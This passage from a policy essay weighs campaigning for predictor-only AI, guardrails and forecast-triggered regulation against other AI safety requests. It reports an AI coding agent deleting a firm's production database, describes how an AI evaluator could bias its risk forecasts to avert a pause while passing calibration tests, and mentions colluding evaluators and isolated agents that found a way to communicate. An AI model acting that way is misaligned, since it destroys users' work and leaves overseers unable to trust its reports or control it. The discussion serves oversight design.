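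The table below applies the four-part test to the rival requests and the three versions of the tier. The entries are rough judgements.

| Request | Risk removed if granted | Chance of adoption | Main cost | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No untrusted AI designing its successors | Large | Low, though a short wait is likelier | Slower progress for companies | Less careful rivals may catch up |
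| Tools for pacing AI research | None until governments use them, then large | Fair | Government research and diplomacy | Governments may use them badly |
| Amodei's legislative outline | Moderate to large | Uncertain | New regulators, company staff | A weak version may override state laws |
| State disclosure and audit laws | Small by themselves | Already passed in three states | Paperwork and audits | Companies may comply only on paper |
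| Equal access for outside researchers | Moderate but indirect | Fair | Security and computing | Leaks and misuse |
| Snapshots | Small, mostly through research | Fair | Storage and security | Misuse of a model without safeguards |
| Purpose-built predictor | Possibly large, but only after years | Partly granted | Billions of dollars | Someone may build an agent on it |
| Mandate for named uses | Small to moderate | Low | Tools that hospitals and banks lose | Firms may build agents around approved models |

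The other safety requests apply to the systems that worry people most, including those a company uses only internally, while a predictor-only tier mainly protects decisions that people would otherwise make on an agent's advice. The other requests could therefore remove much more risk, but companies and governments resist them more, which offsets some of that advantage.

A calculation shows how these factors trade off. The value of a month's campaigning is the share of total AI risk that the request would remove, multiplied by how much the campaign raises its chance of adoption, and divided by the months of work. For snapshots, with the invented figures below, this is

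0.002 × 0.10 / 2 = 0.0001,

or 100 millionths of the total risk per month.

| Request (all figures invented) | Risk removed if granted | Added chance of adoption | Months of work | Millionths of total risk removed per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshots | 0.2% | 10 points | 2 | 100 |
| Waiting period before a new model helps build the next | 5% | 2 points | 12 | 83 |
| Purpose-built predictor | 2% | 2 points | 12 | 33 |
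| Mandate | 1% | 1 point | 24 | 4 |

Snapshots rank slightly ahead of the waiting period, but the order depends on how much a year of campaigning raises the chance of adoption. If it raised the waiting period's chance by 2.4 percentage points instead of 2, the two would tie, and at 3 points the waiting period would lead by 25%. Nobody can estimate this figure to within half a point. It could be lower than 2, because more than a thousand AI employees and several chief executives already support pacing, and one more campaigner may add little. It could also be higher, because a new majority in Congress may be unusually open to advice while it drafts its first AI bill.

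The uncertainty hardly matters for snapshots. An advocate with a year could work on snapshots for two months and the waiting period for ten, which would remove an expected 1,033 millionths of the risk, compared with 1,000 from a full year on the waiting period. A year on the mandate would remove only 50, and even if that figure were ten times higher, it would be half that of the waiting period. The purpose-built predictor lies in between. It would match the waiting period if campaigning raised its chance of success by 5 percentage points instead of 2, which is plausible when a government has already shown interest.

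### Whether the requests compete for the same resources

The calculation assumes that advocates can move their effort freely from one request to another. Supporters of the tier reply that research money and legislators' attention are partly separate, and events in September support them. On the day Canada and Germany gave LawZero its grant, the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, said she would invite the largest AI laboratories to talks on pacing frontier AI development. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, was in the audience, and has often talked about working with the EU on AI safety. There is no sign that the grant made either government less interested in regulation. If they had not funded LawZero, the money might have gone to other research, but it would not have won votes in the US Congress.

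People's time is harder to separate. Bengio told Wiblin that he works on Scientist AI basically all the time, apart from his policy work. Few other people can get a hearing at the Security Council, so every week he spends on proofs takes time away from the rival requests. Whether that is a good use of his time depends on whether Scientist AI works.

Attention is also scarce inside the companies. Bengio thinks they have the resources to try his design but are too absorbed in small improvements to their current methods, because each fears losing ground to the others. Wiblin suggested that a company might have to move 20% of its staff to the project, and that one already falling behind would be most likely to take the risk. Bengio found this plausible, but neither named a company.

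A company can keep a snapshot with much less effort, since it probably saves intermediate copies anyway. The people who secure models and manage outside access would do the work, and they are busy too. According to InfoCom, Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and more than 100 others will follow. An advocate should therefore ask for a snapshot when a company is already arranging access for evaluators, so that the same staff can handle both.

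### Forecasts that trigger regulation

A predictor may also make other requests work better. Amodei wants the government to be able to block a model whose safeguards are inadequate for its abilities. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, two researchers at the AI Futures Project, object that nobody knows how to reliably determine a model's future dangers. In June 2026 the economist Jason Abaluck proposed having AI forecast those dangers.

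*Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) describes a scheme in which a public agency or a contractor would build several forecasting models on top of frontier ones. These evaluators would have read-only access to each laboratory's code, training runs and research notes. Each would independently estimate the chance of particular disasters over the next one, three, six and 12 months if the laboratory followed its plans. If the chance passed a set limit, regulators would intervene, most naturally by pausing development. They would lift the pause once the forecast risk of resuming had fallen for a fixed period.

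Abaluck wants the questions to be as precise as a betting contract. In his example, OpenAI releases a future GPT-7 before June 2028 without stronger protection against biological misuse. The evaluators estimate the chance that, by June 2029, at least a million people die in an incident to which the model substantially contributed. A regulator using these estimates wouldn't have to wait for a dangerous ability to appear in a test, which might happen only after the danger had begun.

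The tier's supporters want a model with no stake in the outcome for this kind of advice. Abaluck suggests that an extinction risk above 10% within a year would call for immediate action. With a limit at that level, an evaluator that believed the risk was 11% could prevent a pause by reporting 9%, and probably nobody would catch it. If an evaluator put the chance of disaster at 1% for each of 12 releases when the true figure was 3%, there would still be a 69% chance that no disaster happened, compared with 89% if the evaluator had been right. A forecast high enough to stop a release couldn't be checked at all, because the release wouldn't happen.

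Abaluck proposes testing the evaluators on more common events, such as release dates, benchmark scores and minor security incidents. These tests would show whether an evaluator can forecast, but a model with the goal of preventing a pause could answer them all honestly and bias only the forecasts that might lead to one. He also worries that evaluators might collude with the systems they assess, so he would use models from several developers and not tell the laboratories which ones. This worry has become more credible since he wrote, because in the July break-in, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate. A predictor that had never been rewarded for the effects of its outputs would have less incentive to bias its forecasts or collude.

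A laboratory might hide information, or its models might hide code, and Abaluck doubts that anyone can prevent this entirely. Even an honest predictor could only guess at what was missing. In June, Abaluck found that the best models forecast about as well as the median member of the public and still worse than superforecasters. The AI systems that have since roughly caught up with superforecasters rely on models with heavy reinforcement learning, so a regulator that used a predictor alone would probably lose some accuracy and trigger some unnecessary pauses.

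Abaluck's design could avoid this problem because it uses several evaluators. An agency could include one built on a snapshot from before heavy reinforcement learning and watch for a steady gap between its forecasts and the agents'. The agency could send human auditors wherever it found a gap, though the gap wouldn't show which forecast was right. The scheme needs only one such model, running in a secure facility, and Abaluck would limit its output to probabilities and sealed explanations for regulators. These restrictions would also address most of the worry about misuse. The snapshot shouldn't come from the laboratory under assessment, so the agency would need at least two companies to cooperate.

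### Where each version can find support

Asking for snapshots is therefore still worthwhile, provided that advocates don't run a separate campaign for them. If outside researchers are already negotiating for access, adding a request for copies saved before reinforcement learning might take a week or two. With the invented figures above, cutting the work from two months to half a month would raise the return from 100 to 400 millionths per month of work. A company's security team could still refuse, and advocates should then drop the request before it endangers the rest of the agreement.

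A purpose-built predictor makes most sense as a request to research funders, especially in countries that can't regulate the leading laboratories themselves. A campaigner in Berlin has almost no influence over whether Congress passes a waiting period, but may have some over how Germany spends its research budget. The ranking of safety requests depends on how much an advocate can raise each one's chance of adoption, so it differs from one advocate to another. In Washington, where legislators could impose rules on OpenAI and Anthropic directly, asking those legislators to fund a predictor instead would be a poor use of a meeting. The request would be stronger if LawZero showed that its design produces forecasts good enough for a scheme like Abaluck's.

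Other safety requests deserve the effort more than the mandate does. The mandate would need the same legislators and regulators as Amodei's outline, and much of the same drafting time, but it would not cover the models that companies train and use internally. Legislators could remove much of the same risk by requiring a person to approve what software does in a bank or hospital, without first having to define a predictor.

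## The objection that the tier would make agents elsewhere look acceptable

A predictor tier could make the world less safe even if every model in it gave honest advice. Companies and governments might worry less about agents because the tier exists, and then deploy agents they would otherwise have held back or regulated. Tests of the predictors would not detect this harm, because it would come from what people conclude about other systems.

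Hardly anyone has made this argument in print about a predictor tier. Published critics of Scientist AI mostly doubt that it would work. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* agrees with Gwern that predictors will lag behind agents, but supports the short-term plan to have a model predict what might go wrong with a user's request. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* argues that nobody can rely on the guardrail's mathematical guarantee without checking that the predictor's model of the world is adequate, which is the kind of check the guarantee was meant to replace.

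The nearest published idea is "safety-washing", a term modelled on greenwashing. *Beware safety-washing* defines it as misleading people into thinking that a product is safe or that safety is a high priority for a company. Its author claims no expertise and uses hotel towels and egg cartons to illustrate the harms. The case against the tier therefore rests on reasoning and on evidence from other fields.

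### How a predictor could help agents

A company could keep a small predictor programme and take credit for it while deploying agents. *Beware safety-washing* warns of companies that choose whichever approach to safety is convenient, or publicise a safety team without giving it much power. A predictor programme could be used in both ways, because it can run beside the agent business without slowing it. A laboratory that spends $5 billion a year on research computing could spend $5 million of that (0.1%) on predictors and mention them in every submission to a legislature.

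Such a programme could also produce impressive figures. *Safetywashing* (2024) analysed safety benchmarks across dozens of models and found that many scores rise with general ability and training compute, which lets a company present a more capable model as a safer one. Forecasting scores probably have the same weakness. A larger predictor will usually have a better Brier score, but that score does not measure how the company's agents behave.

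Bengio came close to this criticism in his October letter to the companies' staff. He wrote that their existing safety efforts are not slowing a dangerous race enough, since they sometimes conflict with the goal of releasing the next model. He didn't apply the point to predictors.

A mandate could do harm through what it leaves out. The version in UNU's summary names healthcare and finance, so a reader might infer that agents are acceptable in schools, policing and the laboratories' own research. Courts sometimes read laws this way, under a principle called *expressio unius*, which holds that listing some things implicitly excludes others. The inference would be most dangerous for AI systems that design their successors, which a list of sensitive public services would probably omit.

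The guardrail raises the most immediate concern, because LawZero plans to build it first. Be Giant gives Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini as examples of the systems the guardrail would monitor. Bengio and colleagues offered guardrails in 2025 as a pragmatic measure in case society builds powerful agents despite the risks. But a guardrail could affect whether society builds them.

The Straits Times' *AI pioneer calls for digital trails and clearer accountability for AI agents* (2026) reports Bengio's view that agents need far stronger guardrails before businesses can safely deploy them at scale. The article describes a coding agent that deleted the entire production database of PocketOS, a software firm. Other firms that heard about this had a good reason to wait, and a convincing guardrail would remove that reason. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that early versions of Scientist AI would probably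 go to fields such as banking and the military, where caution about agents creates the most demand for a reliable system. He also said that some countries might gain access to more reliable technology, and Wiblin suggested, as an advantage, that they might be able to deploy AI more.

TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* quotes Bengio as saying that the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) ask in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* why anyone would then use the untrusted agent at all. The commercial reason is that the agent already exists and finishes tasks, so the guardrail's customers will be people who want to run agents.

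### When a guardrail raises the risk

Whether a guardrail helps depends on what the company would have done without it. Suppose, using invented figures, that an agent has a 5% chance of causing a serious accident within a year of release. A guardrail would prevent four in five of these accidents, and the company is certain to release the agent if the guardrail is in place.

| Chance of release without a guardrail | Accident risk without a guardrail | Accident risk with a guardrail |
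|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4.5% | 1% |
| 30% | 1.5% | 1% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 1% |

The guardrail raises the risk of an accident only if the chance of release without it is smaller than the share of accidents it fails to prevent, which is 20% here. If it prevented only half of the accidents, the risk with the guardrail would be 2.5%, and the agent with a 30% chance of release would also become more dangerous. An overrated guardrail therefore does harm in more cases than an accurately rated one.

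Most commercial agents today resemble the 90% case, because companies release them with the monitors they already have. The guardrail is more likely to do harm with agents that companies hesitate to release, such as an unusually capable new model or one with control over weapons or payments.

Some people in AI safety make a broader version of this argument, using self-driving cars as an analogy. Researchers who make the cars safer do valuable work, but they also speed up adoption. Similarly, safer language models sell better, and the revenue pays for more capable ones.

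### Cigarettes that seemed safer

Low-tar cigarettes are the best-documented case of a product that reassured people about a danger without reducing it. Smoking machines measured less tar from them, largely because tiny holes in the filter diluted the smoke, but smokers covered the holes with their fingers or lips, or took bigger puffs. In a six-year study of about 940,000 American adults, published by Jeffrey Harris and colleagues in 2004, smokers of low-tar and very-low-tar brands died of lung cancer at about the same rate as smokers of medium-tar filter brands.

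The reassurance may also have kept people smoking. In 2006 Hilary Tindle and colleagues analysed a national survey that included about 12,000 current and former smokers. Of those who had used light cigarettes to reduce health risks, 37% had quit, compared with 53% of those who had never used them. Light cigarettes may not have caused the difference, since people who found it hardest to quit may have been the most likely to switch.

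This evidence applies best to the guardrail. A worried bank could add one and keep using its agent, much as a worried smoker could switch to light cigarettes and keep smoking. But light cigarettes gave almost no protection, whereas a guardrail might stop many accidents. The comparison is much weaker for a predictor that only gives advice, because a finance ministry that consults one doesn't make a bank's agent seem safer to the bank.

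### Climate measures that seem to make emission cuts unnecessary

Geoengineering means deliberately altering the climate, for example by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. Critics have long feared that people who hear about it will lose interest in cutting emissions. In 2016 Christine Merk and colleagues tested this on more than 650 people in Germany, who could spend real money to offset carbon emissions. Those who had read about spraying particles offset more than those who hadn't, apparently because they found the idea threatening.

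Some experiments point the other way. In 2017 Victoria Campbell-Arvai and colleagues gave some of 984 American adults descriptions of removing carbon dioxide from the air. Several of these made climate change seem less threatening, which lowered support for policies to cut emissions. Positive effects partly offset this indirect effect in some groups.

Framing seems to explain part of the disagreement. Kaitlin Raimi and colleagues found in 2019 that Americans' support for emission cuts fell when they read about geoengineering as a major solution or as a disaster. Support fell less when they read about it as a partial solution.

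Studies of energy policy resemble the mandate more closely. In 2019 David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein published six experiments on support for a carbon tax, including one with people involved in policymaking. Support fell when the researchers also offered a cheap measure that enrolled households in green energy by default. A mandate for predictors in hospitals could similarly give legislators an easy alternative to licensing frontier models. In the experiments, support for the tax no longer fell when the researchers explained how little the cheap measure would achieve and made the tax seem less costly.

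All these experiments measured the choices individuals made shortly after reading a text, but legislators hear from lobbyists for months, and AI companies decide on releases with a lot of money at stake. The results suggest that a small measure can weaken support for a large one, but they aren't enough to predict how often this would happen with AI.

### Doing good and then feeling free to do harm

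Moral licensing is the idea that doing one good thing makes people feel free to do a bad one. In a 2009 experiment, Sonya Sachdeva and colleagues asked 46 students to write about themselves using flattering, neutral or unflattering words, then invited them to donate up to $10 to charity. They gave an average of $1.07 after flattering words, $2.71 after neutral ones and $5.30 after unflattering ones.

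The finding has not held up well. Irene Blanken and colleagues failed three times to replicate results from that research. Their later analysis of 91 studies found an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations, which is fairly small. Niclas Kuper and Antonia Bott then corrected for journals' preference for positive results, and their estimates ranged from 0.18 down to slightly below zero. A separate team failed three times to replicate a claim that buying green products makes people more likely to cheat.

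Margaret Ormiston and Elaine Wong studied 49 large American firms and found that firms that had behaved more responsibly towards society tended to behave more irresponsibly later. The sample is small, and other differences between the firms could explain the pattern.

Moral licensing therefore adds little to the case against the tier. A company can use a predictor programme to make its agents look acceptable if regulators and customers give it credit, whether or not its managers feel virtuous. The tobacco and carbon-tax evidence deserves more weight because it concerns that kind of reassurance.

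### Agents are spreading anyway

Supporters of the tier reply that it may do little to make agents look more acceptable, because the leading companies already sell agents and use them in their own research, and they didn't need a predictor to justify this. They add that if an agent will be sold anyway, a guardrail can only make it safer.

The reply is right about ordinary coding and office agents, but some decisions are still open. Anthropic's delay to its next model shows that a company can still choose to wait, and banks and armed forces are still deciding how much authority to give software. A trusted guardrail could end such a delay early.

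A working alternative could also make agents look less acceptable. In *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Has a Plan to Make AI More Trustworthy* (Booth, 2025), Bengio says that the choice between accepting agents and giving up the benefits of AI is a false one. He told 80,000 Hours that governments hesitate to regulate because they fear giving rivals an advantage, and that demonstrably safe and competent AI would make regulation much easier.

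For this to work, the predictor has to do something that people now want an agent for. If officials could get good advice on a bank rescue from a predictor, a company could no longer claim that such advice requires an agent. The guardrail is no evidence against such claims, because it has no use until somebody runs an agent. LawZero's plan to build agents later will also make it harder to present the project as proof that the world can manage without agents.

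Bengio himself wants rules as well as technical work. He wrote in September that correcting agents' misbehaviour takes both effective governance and a different way of training. The day before Canada and Germany announced their grant to LawZero, he said that AI's power must be governed "through institutions, treaties, and democratic safeguards" (The Korea Times, *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio*, 2026). He has also said that a guardrail isn't the full answer and would mainly buy time for a better design.

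Other people may drop these qualifications. Be Giant's enthusiastic article about LawZero complains that policymakers "keep asking the wrong questions" and says regulation alone can't bring AI under control. That view is defensible, but a lobbyist could easily shorten it to an argument for funding LawZero instead of regulating AI.

*Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)* ("p(doom)" is the probability of an AI catastrophe) raises another problem with voluntary adoption, arguing that cautious laboratories adopt optional safeguards and slow down while reckless ones pull ahead. The opposite worry is that a guardrail speeds up releases. Binding rules for every laboratory would help with both problems.

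### Wording that would lower the risk

Tobacco law shows that changing labels is not enough. The United States banned words such as "light" from cigarette packets in 2010, and manufacturers switched to colours, so Marlboro Lights became Marlboro Gold. Gregory Connolly and Hillel Alpert found that 92% of smokers could still easily identify their usual brand a year later. A disclaimer on a predictor could fail the same way if everyone still treated the predictor as evidence of a company's good character.

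A more useful model is the same law's requirement that a company show a tobacco product would benefit the health of the whole population before marketing it as less harmful. Regulators have to consider whether people who would otherwise quit will switch to the product, and whether non-smokers will take it up. A regulator could judge guardrails by a similar standard, counting both the accidents they prevent and the agents that companies would release because of them.

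Each version of the ask needs its own wording:

- A laboratory that provides snapshots should agree that doing so earns no exemption, credit or lighter oversight for any other system, and should publish the programme's budget and staff numbers whenever it advertises the programme.
- Funders of a purpose-built predictor should describe it as a partial measure. If it becomes a guardrail, their contract should require anyone who uses it to assess the agent first as though the guardrail were absent.
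- A mandate should state that it doesn't authorise agents in any use it leaves out, and that existing duties continue to apply there.

A clause in a law or contract can bind a company, but it can't stop people from assuming that somebody has dealt with the problem. Advocates can do more to prevent that assumption by mentioning the tier's limits whenever they promote it. In the carbon-tax experiments, telling people that the cheap measure would achieve little did not reduce their support for it.

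### What would show that the harm was real

Researchers could test the effect on opinion before anyone builds the tier. They would describe pending rules for agents to three groups, tell two of them about the tier, and give one of those two the protective wording as well. If about 60% of people support the rules, a survey with 1,500 people per group would have a good chance of detecting a drop of five percentage points. Legislative staff would be more informative subjects than the public, but much harder to recruit in such numbers.

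Real decisions would be stronger evidence. If companies cited their predictor programmes when they opposed rules for agents, and legislators then gave the same reason for weakening those rules, the programmes would have caused the harm that critics fear. Press releases that only promote a predictor would not show this.

A company could record in advance whether it would release each agent without a guardrail, and let an outside evaluator keep the record. If the company later released several agents marked "do not release" and cited the guardrail as the justification, the guardrail would clearly be changing its decisions. The evaluator would then have to compare the accidents those agents caused with the accidents the guardrail prevented in agents the company would have released anyway.
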